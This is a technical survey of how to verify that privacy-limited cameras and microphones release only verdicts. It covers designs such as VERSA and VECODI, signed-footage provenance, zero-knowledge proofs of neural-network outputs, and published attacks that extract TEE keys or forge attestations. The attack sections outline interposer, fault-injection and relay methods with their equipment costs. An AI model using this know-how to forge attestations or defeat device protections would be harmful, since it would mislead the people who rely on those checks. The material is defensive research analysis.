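Attestation can reveal bad firmware only after someone has installed it, and by then the pictures may have leaked. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, which stops unauthorised software from reading the sensor. The protection starts when the sensor's signal becomes digital, and it holds even if an attacker controls all the other software on the device.

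VERSA adds a small circuit beside the processor of a microcontroller, a simple computer on one chip. The circuit monitors which instruction is running and which memory addresses the chip is using. Sensor readings appear at known addresses, which stay locked by default. A trusted controller, such as a server or home hub, can unlock them for one run of one program. It does this with a token:

token = HMAC(KDF(counter, K), program)

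K is a secret that the controller shares with the device. KDF turns K and a rising counter into a key for one use, and HMAC uses that key to compute a hash of the program's code. The process then works as follows:

1. The controller sends the program, the counter and the token.
2. The device recomputes the token from the program in its own memory. If the two match, the circuit unlocks the sensor.
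3. The program runs from its first instruction to its last. Nothing may interrupt it, and no other part of the chip may access memory directly.
4. The program erases its working memory before it ends, and the circuit locks the sensor again.

If software breaks a rule, the circuit resets the chip, and start-up code wipes the memory before other software can run. Malware could therefore stop the sensor from working, but it could not read the sensor or recover data that an authorised program had left in memory.

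The first rule gives an idea of how exact the specification is:

G: (sensor read ∧ PC ∉ ER) → reset

G means "at all times", PC is the address of the current instruction, and ER is the memory region holding the authorised program. The formula requires a reset whenever anything reads the sensor while the processor runs code outside that region. Another rule keeps the sensor locked after a run or a reset until a new token passes the check.

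De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote 11 such rules and used a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, to confirm that the circuit follows them. A second computer-checked proof showed that the rules together ensure that only an authorised program reads the sensor and that it runs in full. A conventional written proof showed that forging a token would require breaking VRASED, the earlier attestation system that checks the tokens. The paper gives two different times for the model checking, five minutes and nearly four hours, and either is practical on a desktop computer.

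This is unusually strong evidence for a sensor, but the proofs assume that the processor follows its specification and that nobody physically attacks the hardware. They also do not cover mistakes in the authorised program, so the controller must look for those before issuing a token.

The circuit needs little extra hardware. It added 255 look-up tables and 50 registers, the small units from which engineers build circuits on a programmable chip, increases of about 14% and 7% over the plain processor. Checking the token took 100 to 200 milliseconds in tests with three small programs, including one for a motion sensor and one for a temperature sensor.

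A camera would be much harder to protect this way. The prototype's processor can address about 64 kilobytes of memory, while a 12-megapixel picture takes 12 megabytes even at one byte per pixel. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues expect designers could adapt the approach to more powerful chips. But such chips often move pictures into memory using direct memory access, which VERSA forbids during a run, so VERSA's rules would probably need to change.

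Frequent use also wears the flash memory, because every authorisation updates a counter stored there. Each storage location typically survives at least 10,000 writes, a number it could reach in less than three hours at one authorisation a second. The paper suggests moving the counter between locations or using another kind of storage.

For people in the square, VERSA's protection depends mainly on who acts as the controller, because VERSA assumes that the controller authorises only correct code. If the city holds the key, VERSA protects the camera from hackers but lets the city authorise a program that exports every picture. VERSA also gives outsiders no evidence of the limit it enforces. They could not check the tokens, because anyone with the secret needed to check a token can also create one.

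An independent body could hold the key instead. The city then could not run a new program on the camera's pictures without that body's approval, much as Drexler suggests for sensitive changes. The body could issue tokens in batches rather than approve each picture separately. This would protect strongly against unwanted updates, as long as nobody extracted the key from the camera.

### A signed result from a neural network

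VECODI addresses a problem that the other prototypes mostly avoid: a neural network may not fit in a cheap chip's protected memory. Kiri and colleagues used the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with a 110 MHz Arm processor and 64 kilobytes of working memory in its secure world. The image-recognition network they chose takes up about 76 kilobytes. Putting the network's software in the secure world would also be risky, because a bug in it could expose the signing key.

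VECODI runs the network in ordinary memory that the secure world temporarily closes to other software. The secure world first checks the hashes of the program and model. It then turns off interrupts and starts the program, which reads the camera and immediately runs the network on the picture. When the program finishes, the secure world erases the program's working memory and signs a proof of execution. The signature covers the program, the model's identity, a counter, any public settings and the result. It does not cover the picture, so a checker can verify the result without seeing who was in view.

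Keeping the network out of the secure world reduced the code there from 34,865 lines to 1,523, which Kiri and colleagues report as a 95.64% smaller trusted computing base. The remaining code stays the same when a developer changes the network or the camera driver, so an auditor would not have to audit it again. The count covers only the functions that VECODI adds, not Trusted Firmware-M, the general-purpose software that also runs in the secure world.

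The reduction protects the signing key and other secure functions from bugs in the neural network's software, but it gives the verdict less protection. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the verdict if the program that reads the camera and runs the network has a vulnerability. All that code is therefore still part of the trusted computing base for the verdict.

Over 100 runs, VECODI raised the average time from 1,160.93 to 1,161.76 milliseconds, an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. The overhead figure excludes another 230 milliseconds for signing the proof, because a rival design would also have to sign its results.

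Those runs used a stored picture, but in a separate case study the board received pictures from a camera over a serial cable. Ten runs averaged 1,428.42 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,427.57 without it. At that rate, the setup could process about 2,500 pictures an hour, plenty for detecting whether a room is occupied. A violence detector would probably need a faster chip, since someone could throw a punch between two pictures. It might also need a larger model that compares several pictures.

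The team tried one example of each kind of attack it had considered. The board blocked attempts to read the protected part of the model and to overwrite protected code. It also rejected a replayed request, one that exceeded the authorised number of requests, and one with a forged model identity. These tests show that the intended checks worked, but they were not a search for unexpected weaknesses.

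VECODI's assumptions suit a company that wants to protect its model from customers. They include trusting the model provider, who also writes the code that reads the camera, and they exclude physical attacks such as measuring side channels, inducing faults or altering the hardware. In the square, the provider is the vendor, which might cheat, and the city has physical access to the camera for years. A dishonest vendor could write a program that copies each picture into ordinary memory before returning a correctly signed verdict.

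Keeping a model confidential also conflicts with letting outsiders check it. The experiment encrypted the network's last three layers so that the device's owner could not steal them. Those layers produce the final scores, and the work on "honest-but-curious" networks found that a model can hide a second, sensitive attribute in such scores. A signature would confirm that the same secret layers ran every time, but outsiders could not examine them. VECODI's underlying system can also run programs without secret data, so a vendor willing to let competitors copy its model could publish all of it.

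The design is not meant to prevent other software from reading the camera between runs. The protected program runs in the chip's non-secure state, so the camera has to be accessible from that state. Ordinary software could probably take its own pictures whenever the program was not running, which VERSA's lock is meant to prevent.

### The designs against the five claims

The four designs give different kinds of evidence, partly because their designers were protecting different people. The table assumes that the protected hardware works and that nobody has extracted its keys.

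| Claim | TrustCAM | open-opticon | VERSA | VECODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which code runs | Yes, if the TrustCenter is honest | Yes in principle, but so far only on an emulator | Only the controller can check | Yes for the program and model, but not the other software |
| The input came from this sensor | Yes for the photographed barcode | No, because the test used a sound file | The program reads the sensor directly, but outsiders get no proof | Yes, if the provider's camera code is correct |
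| The device computed the output as stated | No proof for individual results | Yes, if the attested firmware is sound | The program runs in full, but outsiders get no proof | Yes, if the provider's program is sound |
| Nothing else leaves | No, the camera handles footage | Depends on the source code and a protected microphone | Blocks all unauthorised software, but not a leaky authorised program | Not a goal |
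| Updates will not change this | A new check reveals the change | A new check reveals the change | New code needs the controller's approval | A new program or model changes the proof |

VERSA's lock and VECODI's proof would complement each other, since the lock controls who reads the sensor and the proof shows outsiders how a result was produced. But even with both, the authorised program could send out more than its verdict, so its output would still need a cap.

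A signature also cannot prove that what the camera records is a real event. Someone could hold a screen showing a fight in front of the lens, and the hardware would correctly attest that the picture came through the camera and that the model reported violence. Police would then arrive at a square where no one was fighting.

### Signed footage and discarded footage

Most work on signed cameras aims instead to show that a video is authentic. C2PA, a standard for recording where media files come from, lets a camera attach a signed record to its footage. Vronicle also tracks edits. The camera signs the video, then each editing filter runs in its own TEE and adds to the record. A viewer can check which camera took the video and which filters it passed through, in what order. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues) moves the signing into the camera module, so the viewer does not have to trust the rest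 of the device. Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* (2022) describes a similar approach on a phone, with the signing keys in protected hardware.

These systems prove something about a file that the viewer already has. The signature is just as valid if the camera kept a copy or sent the video to other people. Proving that a sensor released no picture it was supposed to withhold is harder because there is no file to sign. The evidence has to rule out every route by which a picture could have left the sensor during the entire time it was on.

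Vronicle could let a viewer confirm that a genuine filter had blurred someone's face. But in the prototype, the camera uploads the original video to a cloud server, which applies the filter. The proof that the filter blurred the face is sound, but it isn't evidence that the unblurred original has been deleted. By contrast, open-opticon describes its aim as "provenance of restraint, not of content".

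Failing at each aim also has different consequences. If someone signs a fake video, other footage or witnesses may later contradict it, and a court can exclude it. If a narrow sensor secretly sends out pictures, its signed verdicts remain correct and do not reveal the leak, and discovering it later does not bring the pictures back. However, authentic footage can help someone challenge a false accusation.

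Some projects have tried to prove simpler limits on sensors. *Ditio*, by Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, describes logs that let an auditor check whether someone used a device's camera or microphone. Such a log could show that a camera stayed off during a private meeting, but it would be of little use for a gunshot detector, which has to listen all the time. *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* (De Vaere and Perrig, 2023) addresses that harder case with a framework that lets manufacturers guarantee limits on how a smart speaker uses microphone data. The framework isolates the software that handles the data and clears its memory.

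Hardware outside the attested system is harder to rule out. Winkler and Rinner concede that an operator could fairly easily put two processing boards in one camera housing. The trustworthy board would respond to attestation requests from people's phones while the other did something else with the pictures. Signed footage from the first board would still be authentic, but a claim that the camera had discarded its footage would be false. They suggest that someone other than the operator or manufacturer, perhaps a government agency, should certify the cameras. Bystanders checking a camera with their phones would then still depend on an inspector having looked inside the housing.

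## Attacks on the hardware behind attestation

A signed verdict is trustworthy only if the key that signed it is secret. Someone who copies the key out of a chip can sign any measurement or verdict, and the newspaper checking the camera over the square would still see a valid signature. In autumn 2025, university researchers showed they could steal such keys from current server processors using equipment that a hobbyist could afford.

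Few cameras contain a server processor, but many send their data to one. If the camera over the square is too weak to run a good violence detector, it could encrypt its video and send it to a server, where the detector runs inside a TEE and releases only alerts. People in the square would then depend on the server's attestation as well as the camera's.

### A circuit board between processor and memory

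Server processors keep most of their working data in separate memory modules, and a TEE encrypts what it stores there. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent.

The three attacks of 2025 all used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, traces them to the choice of deterministic encryption. Encrypting the same data with the same key always produces the same output, and an attacker can exploit the repetition. Early versions of SGX, on personal computers, used a stronger method, but they encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory. Applying that method to the terabytes in a server would slow the server badly.

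Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an interposer costing less than 50 euros that defeated SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now in common use. KU Leuven warned that anyone who can reach the motherboard, such as maintenance staff, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that attacks of this kind expose protected memory in readable form. Intel's TEEs hold their attestation key in that memory, so an attacker can take the key and forge attestations.

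A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap on the same day, 30 September 2025. It also worked on DDR4 servers, but only against SGX. The interposer used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the team obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and that Intel's own checking software accepted attestations forged with it. The researchers used one forgery to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain and received the secret that its computers share.

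Four weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, much the same team, published *TEE.fail*, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory. They again spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They took the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign attestations for software running with no protection. On AMD's chips they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is a serious leak but not a forged AMD attestation.

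To carry out TEE.fail, an attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Goodin reports that the physical part takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity* gives a figure of about 15 minutes. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and the attacker can take it away afterwards.

The attack also affected Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which often run AI models. Nvidia did not tie its attestation reports to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a report from a processor in someone else's computer. Goodin quotes their conclusion that users could believe their AI chats were protected when they were "running in the clear". A cloud service that analyses video from a public square could mislead people in the same way.

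In September 2026, some of the Battering RAM researchers and new collaborators published a successor for DDR5, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues). *DDRop* describes a board with $159 of parts that makes a server treat old data as current. The board takes minutes to install, and an attacker who controls the server's software can do the rest remotely. On TDX, a virtual machine with a backdoor can then pass attestation as a trusted one.

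Intel's optional, stronger mode for TDX prevented the researchers from reading other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging attestation for their own machines. Forgery is the greater threat to people in the square, because a city that rented the server would run its own virtual machine and might want to secretly replace the detector.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Equipment | Forged attestations |
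|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Possible on Intel chips, according to Sakurai |
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Yes |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Nvidia | Under $1,000 | Yes for Intel; borrowed reports for Nvidia |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Yes for TDX |

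### The dispute over threat models

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks on memory fall outside their threat models, meaning the attacks their designers are trying to stop. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) states that the company planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of affected server processors and leaves the company's position unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can repair the encryption in existing processors, so these machines will probably stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

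The chip makers can reasonably argue that they designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator supplies the guards and locks. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against attacks on memory would involve significant trade-offs in cost. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and thinks it was a bad idea to try to remove the cloud company from the list of parties a customer must trust. She says the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive to force the company to hand over customers' data.

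But other companies have promised much more. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed protection even against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic wrote that a TEE includes protections against physical attacks, and Meta made a similar statement. He counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. HD Moore, a security researcher, was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp had further protections to stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

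Intel has since described more explicitly, in a technical paper (Intel, 2026), what its memory protection does against physical attackers. It keeps data confidential from an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, as a thief might, but not from one who watches it change. It gives no protection against an attacker who replays old data. Software can make the encrypted data repeat less often by mixing in random values that change with every write, but this takes extra storage.

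AMD has also made an exception to its rule for an attack that let researchers run their own code on the security processor inside its server chips. This attack again required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places it outside the threat model but offers updates anyway, with the first dated December 2025. Firmware updates could help in this case, but the weakness in memory encryption is in the circuits.

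### Forgeries made in software

Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so the chip maker cannot dismiss them on that ground. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine from the cloud company's own software. The Fabricked attack lets that software read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack that can produce valid reports. A third, *SKYFALL*, leaks data from protected virtual machines.

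*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack that may do the most lasting damage. The attack uses software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which derive their attestation keys from that secret. Someone who has the secret could probably sign reports that show the latest firmware, so updating the chip would not restore trust in it.

### The chips inside sensors

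Phones, cameras and smart speakers mostly use Arm processors. Many rely on TrustZone, which separates a secure world from a normal one and which open-opticon uses for its microphone. TrustZone alone does not encrypt the memory outside the chip, so someone who opens a camera and taps its memory may be able to read the pictures.

Most published attacks on TrustZone exploit flaws in the software that runs in the secure world. David Cerdeira and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems*, studied systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. They reviewed documented vulnerabilities, examined some of the firmware themselves, and found critical flaws across these systems. They also found design choices that made any single bug more dangerous:

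- The secure world contained far too much code.
- Hardware drivers often ran with the secure operating system's full privileges.
- Common defences against memory corruption were weak or missing.

Designs like open-opticon's need a microphone driver in the secure world, which adds code that an attacker can probe. Manufacturers have had six years to fix the bugs described in the survey, but a camera on a pole may go without updates for a long time.

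In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Alon Shakevsky, Eyal Ronen and Avishai Wool (2022) studied five generations of Samsung Galaxy phones, from the S8 to the S21. They found that an attacker who controlled Android could recover cryptographic keys that were supposed to stay in TrustZone's secure world, because of a mistake in how the keys were encrypted. Newer phones no longer made the mistake by default, but the researchers could force them back to the older, flawed format. They then used the attack to log in to a website that relied on a key in the phone's hardware. Samsung issued fixes in 2021. If a sensor had stored its signing key this way, an intruder could have signed false verdicts from another computer.

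Cheaper sensors use microcontrollers with a smaller version of the technology, TrustZone-M, as VECODI's test board does. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Marvin Saß, Richard Mitev and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi (2023) attacked four such chips by fault injection, disturbing a chip's power supply at chosen moments so that it makes errors. Chip makers had mostly prepared for one fault at a time, because several coordinated faults seemed impractical. The researchers injected four in a row, taking one day on average, and overcame the chips' protections, including two chips' countermeasures against fault injection. The attack requires having the chip on a workbench. VECODI's guarantees don't cover such attacks, so its signature would prove less about a camera that its owner can physically access.

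### Which device answered?

An attacker can also cheat without stealing a key. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Bryan Parno, 2008) describes the cuckoo attack, in which someone sits at a computer infected with malware and asks its security chip for an attestation. The malware forwards the request to a second computer, which the attacker owns and has kept in the approved condition. The second computer's answer passes every check because it comes from a genuine chip and includes the right nonce and measurement, but it describes the wrong computer.

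A bystander in the square would face the same problem if the city mounted a different camera on the pole and kept an approved one in a cupboard to answer every attestation challenge.

Parno considered ways to connect a person directly with the right chip. The manufacturer could, for instance, print a fingerprint of the chip's key on the case or provide a dedicated socket that malware cannot intercept. These methods suit an owner who can touch the computer and trusts its case. A bystander cannot reach a socket on a pole, and the city could put up a label with another chip's fingerprint. TrustCAM's exchange of barcodes suits a public place better, despite its short range.

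Relay attacks also threaten connections to cloud servers. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested connections, which combine attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's attestation while the user's data went to a malicious server. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

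Sakurai is less pessimistic. If the attestation covers the server's certificate as well as a random number, a relay should work only when a private key has leaked, which in Sakurai's analysis takes a physical attack. The defence then depends on where the server is and who has physical access to it, which ordinary attestation does not show. Daniel Genkin, who worked on WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

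### Vouching for a particular machine

Since better memory encryption needs new hardware, several groups have proposed that someone trustworthy should vouch for each machine's location or owner. Most of the proposals rely on a number unique to each processor. Sakurai compares five:

| Proposal | Who vouches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel's TEEs |
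| AMD's VLEK, a special signing key | A cloud company registered with AMD | Covers only AMD's TEE, and seems closed to other organisations |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Needs costly checks, such as witnesses on site, and a majority vote |
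| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Relies on that organisation to guard the machine |

In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, an organisation signs a certificate containing the processor's number. The checker verifies the attestation as usual, then compares the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. A relay from an unlisted machine fails because the numbers differ. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel servers. The design also covers Arm's newer TEE for whole virtual machines, but Sakurai tested that part on an emulator because no production hardware existed.

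The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker, which helps when it sells a machine or suspects an attack. Proof of Cloud is slower but does not require trusting a single organisation. According to *Physical integrity*, only the basic level of Proof of Cloud was working when that article appeared. At that level, people went in person to check which company held a given machine.

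These schemes work best against outsiders. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. If the city signed certificates for its own cameras, a bystander would learn that a camera belonged to the city, the party the bystander is worried about.

An independent inspector could instead visit each camera after installation, record its chip's number and publish a signed certificate. This would expose a relay from any camera without a certificate, but not that someone had moved a certified camera to a cupboard, because its chip would still have the right number. To detect that, the inspector would have to return without warning or seal the housing in a way that shows tampering.

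### When the suspect owns the device

Physical access is rare in a large data centre. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and leave, and several people would probably notice. A customer who mainly fears outsiders and trusts the cloud company to guard the building can therefore tolerate the exclusion of physical attacks.

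The city can take down a camera with just a ladder, say it is for maintenance, keep it on a workbench for a month and practise attacks on spare units of the same model. As Goodin points out about servers, people who attack machines they operate don't need stealth and can use bulkier equipment. An owner can also easily spend a day on fault injection, which would be a long time for an intruder. The chip maker's assumption that the operator provides physical security fails here, because the operator is one of the parties the attestation is supposed to restrain.

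Blockchain networks have already tested this arrangement. Many let strangers run the network's computers at home and relied on attestation to stop them from reading other people's transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could read confidential orders and trade ahead of them undetected. *Physical integrity* reviewed how networks responded to WireTap and TEE.fail. Every network that published a response either already had rules on who could join or added some, and none promised to stay open to anyone with a valid attestation.

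This is fairly strong evidence against relying on attestation alone when the owner might be the attacker, because these networks had money at stake and had chosen TEEs to avoid trusting operators. A camera's footage may attract less skilled attackers than a blockchain's funds do, but a police force that wanted the footage could hire a specialist.

If a large cloud company ran the analysis, the city would no longer control the server, though it would still control the camera. A government could also compel the company to act. *Physical integrity* notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient from telling the customer. Goodin found it unclear whether a government could order a cloud company to attack its own TEEs. The chip maker is another possible target because, as Sakurai notes, it knows either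 the attestation key or the secret behind it.

Adding operators would help with false alarms but not with leaks. *Physical integrity* points out that if several independent operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. However, each additional operator who holds the data could also leak it. If a civil liberties group ran a second camera over the square, it could show that the city had invented a fight, but there would be two sets of pictures to protect.

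A stolen key lets a city run different software on the camera and still pass a remote check, but it would not defeat the sealed person detector that Warden and colleagues proposed, which does not depend on a key. To get pictures out of that detector, the owner would have to rebuild the device, and an inspector could discover the change by opening it with a screwdriver.

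## Zero-knowledge proofs for camera and microphone outputs

If someone steals the signing key of the camera over the square, every verdict it reports is in doubt. A zero-knowledge proof is evidence about the computation itself, so it would remain valid even if someone had taken over the camera's processor. But generating the proof takes much more computing than running the model.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, list three properties a zero-knowledge proof must have. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, nobody can convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. Many practical systems relax the second property slightly and rule out only cheating provers with realistic computing power.

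### From a picture to a proof

Proving a neural network's answer takes five steps:

1. Commit: the vendor turns the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into a short fingerprint called a commitment. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, and the vendor cannot later claim that it stands for different ones. The camera commits to the picture in the same way.
2. Round: neural networks calculate with fractions, but these proofs use whole numbers. The developer multiplies each number by a fixed scale and rounds it, so that 0.75 becomes 75 at a scale of 100.
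3. Write constraints: software turns each layer of the network into equations that hold only if someone calculated the layer correctly.
4. Prove: the prover runs the network, keeps every intermediate value, and computes a proof that all these values satisfy the equations.
5. Verify: the checker tests the proof against the two commitments and the verdict, without seeing the picture.

Because of the rounding, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one the vendor trained, so anyone measuring the error rate should test the rounded version.

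### One neuron with small numbers

Suppose a detector has a single neuron that looks at two pixels. Its weights are 0.75 and −0.5, it adds 0.25 to the result, and it raises an alarm at 1.5 or more. Multiplying these by 4 gives 3, −2, 1 and 6. The secret pixels, x₁ and x₂, are 5 and 4, on a scale from 0 to 7. The neuron's sum is:

s = 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 + 1 = 8

Many networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. Here the sum is positive, so the output y is also 8. That is above 6, so the detector raises an alarm.

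To prove the alarm, the prover has to show that it knows values of x₁, x₂, s and y that satisfy these constraints:

- x₁ and x₂ are in a public table of the numbers 0 to 7.
- s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.
- y × (y − s) = 0, so y is either zero or equal to s.
- y, y − s and y − 6 are all in a public table of the numbers 0 to 31.

The tables are necessary because the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number. If the prime is 97, then 96 + 1 = 0, and −2 is the same as 95. "Not negative" therefore has no meaning until a table lists the numbers that count as not negative. Requiring y − 6 to be in that table ensures that the output, y, is at least the alarm level of 6.

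The checker also needs a way to test the sum without seeing the pixels. Many systems use a method called sumcheck. To prove that 3 × 5 + (−2) × 4 = 7, the prover draws one line through the two weights and another through the two pixels:

w(t) = 3 − 5t

x(t) = 5 − t

At t = 0 the lines give the first weight and pixel, and at t = 1 they give the second. Multiplying them gives:

q(t) = 5t² − 28t + 15

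The prover sends q to the checker, who confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 15 − 8 = 7. The checker then picks a random t, say 10, and calculates q(10) = 235, which wraps round to 41. The prover opens the two commitments at that point, giving w(10) = 50 and x(10) = 92 after wrapping. Their product is 4,600, which also wraps round to 41, so the checker accepts.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 9 would have to send a different q. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two places, so a random choice among 97 values would expose the lie in at least 95 of the 97 cases. Real systems often use primes about 256 bits long, which makes the chance of missing a false claim negligible. They also handle much longer sums. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

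Opening the pixel line at t = 10 reveals something about the pixels. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to mix in random numbers so that the values the checker sees could have come from any input.

### Proofs of edited pictures and sound

Researchers first applied these methods to cameras to fight faked pictures. A camera can sign a photograph, but cropping it or blurring a face breaks the signature. *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) proved that a published picture resulted from permitted edits to a signed original, without revealing the original. It handled pictures of 1280 by 720 pixels, while earlier systems had managed only 128 by 128. Checking a proof took as little as 5.6 milliseconds, and making one cost as little as $0.48.

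Kang and colleagues could also keep the edited picture secret and publish only its hash. They suggested feeding the hidden picture into a machine learning model, for example to identify someone. The camera over the square would need a similar chain, from a signed picture to a smaller copy to a verdict.

Kang then tried the idea on sound, aiming to prove that edited audio came from a real recording and not from an AI voice generator (Zero Knowledge podcast, *bonus zkpod ai attested audio experiment with daniel kang*). *Trust the Voice, Hide the Source* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a more efficient method. In a test that removed 16,384 samples from a recording of 524,288, which would be about one second out of 33 at 16,000 samples a second, it produced the proof 398 times faster than a general-purpose system and used less than a 1,600th of the memory. The method also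 hides which recorder in an authorised group made the recording. That protects a journalist's source, but people in the square would want to know which camera produced the answer.

Memory was long the main obstacle for large pictures. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) reports that an earlier system needed up to 309 gigabytes of memory and more than 21 minutes on a 64-core server to prove that one filter had been applied correctly to a high-definition picture. VIMz divides the edit into many identical steps and repeatedly folds the proof of one step into the next, so the computer needs only enough memory for one step. Even for 33-megapixel pictures, it used at most 10 gigabytes. The proofs were under 11 kilobytes, and checking one took less than a second.

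*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) proved on a laptop that a picture was a crop of a signed 33-megapixel original, which took 6.6 minutes and 27 gigabytes of memory. On the same laptop, another system, VerITAS, ran out of memory on images larger than 4 megapixels.

Greiner and colleagues also found a privacy flaw in VerITAS. Both systems treat an edit as:

edited picture = A × original + e

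Here A describes how to select or mix the pixels, and e holds small corrections. When software turns a colour picture grey, e contains the rounding error for every pixel. VerITAS reveals these errors, and Greiner and colleagues warn that a checker could use them to reconstruct the original with high fidelity. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small. A proof that a narrow sensor's verdict is correct could likewise expose the picture through a detail that its designers thought harmless.

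### Sensors that prove a verdict

A sensor's verdict is like an edit that reduces 12 million pixels to a yes or a no. It is harder to prove than a crop because the neural network that produces it has many layers, with nonlinear steps such as ReLU between them.

Akgul, Eplik and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-SenseLM*, apply proofs to Wi-Fi sensing, in which a model detects people from the way their movements disturb radio signals. The proof covers four points:

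- The data going into the model passes basic sanity checks.
- The model version and the alarm threshold are the registered ones.
- The reported action follows the agreed rules.
- The rounded network produced the logged action and confidence from the recorded stretch of signal.

The operator of the aggression detector that ProPublica tested could greatly change the number of alarms without changing the code. Registering the threshold addresses this problem. ZK-SenseLM can also abstain when its confidence is low, and the proof covers the setting that determines when it abstains.

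*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a proof that a deepfake detector ran correctly on a video frame that stays private. This is close to what the square needs, since the checker learns the verdict without seeing the frame.

open-opticon, whose microphone signs its verdicts inside a TEE, also offers a zero-knowledge proof of its sound detector. The proof takes about a minute per clip, so the project uses it for later audits and relies on the TEE for live verdicts. If the clips are about as long as the one-second recording in its sample run, proving is roughly 60 times too slow to keep up. The detector is also far simpler than a neural network.

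The project has combined the two kinds of evidence in a program on an Ethereum test network. The program returns a verdict only if the proof and the device's signature are both valid and agree. Someone who had broken the TEE could still listen to the sound but could no longer invent a verdict that contradicted it.

*Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest proofs. They are designed for cars that warn each other about things their drivers cannot see. One car might detect a cyclist behind a building and broadcast the position, along with a proof that its report meets a public policy, such as a minimum confidence. In one test, making the proof took 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor and checking it took 1 millisecond.

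That is fast enough for video, but the proof starts from the neural network's output and leaves out the network itself, because Hasan and colleagues consider proving a whole model too computationally demanding for a car. A similar proof for the square could show that the reported score was above the published threshold, but not that the published model had produced the score.

### How far behind the camera are the proofs?

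A camera that takes 30 pictures a second allows 33 milliseconds for each. The best recent results for image networks are hundreds of times slower:

| Source | What the proof covers | Proving time | Pictures taken in that time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hasan and colleagues | A report meets a public policy | 8 milliseconds | Less than 1 |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | AlexNet, an image network | 9.8 seconds | 295 |
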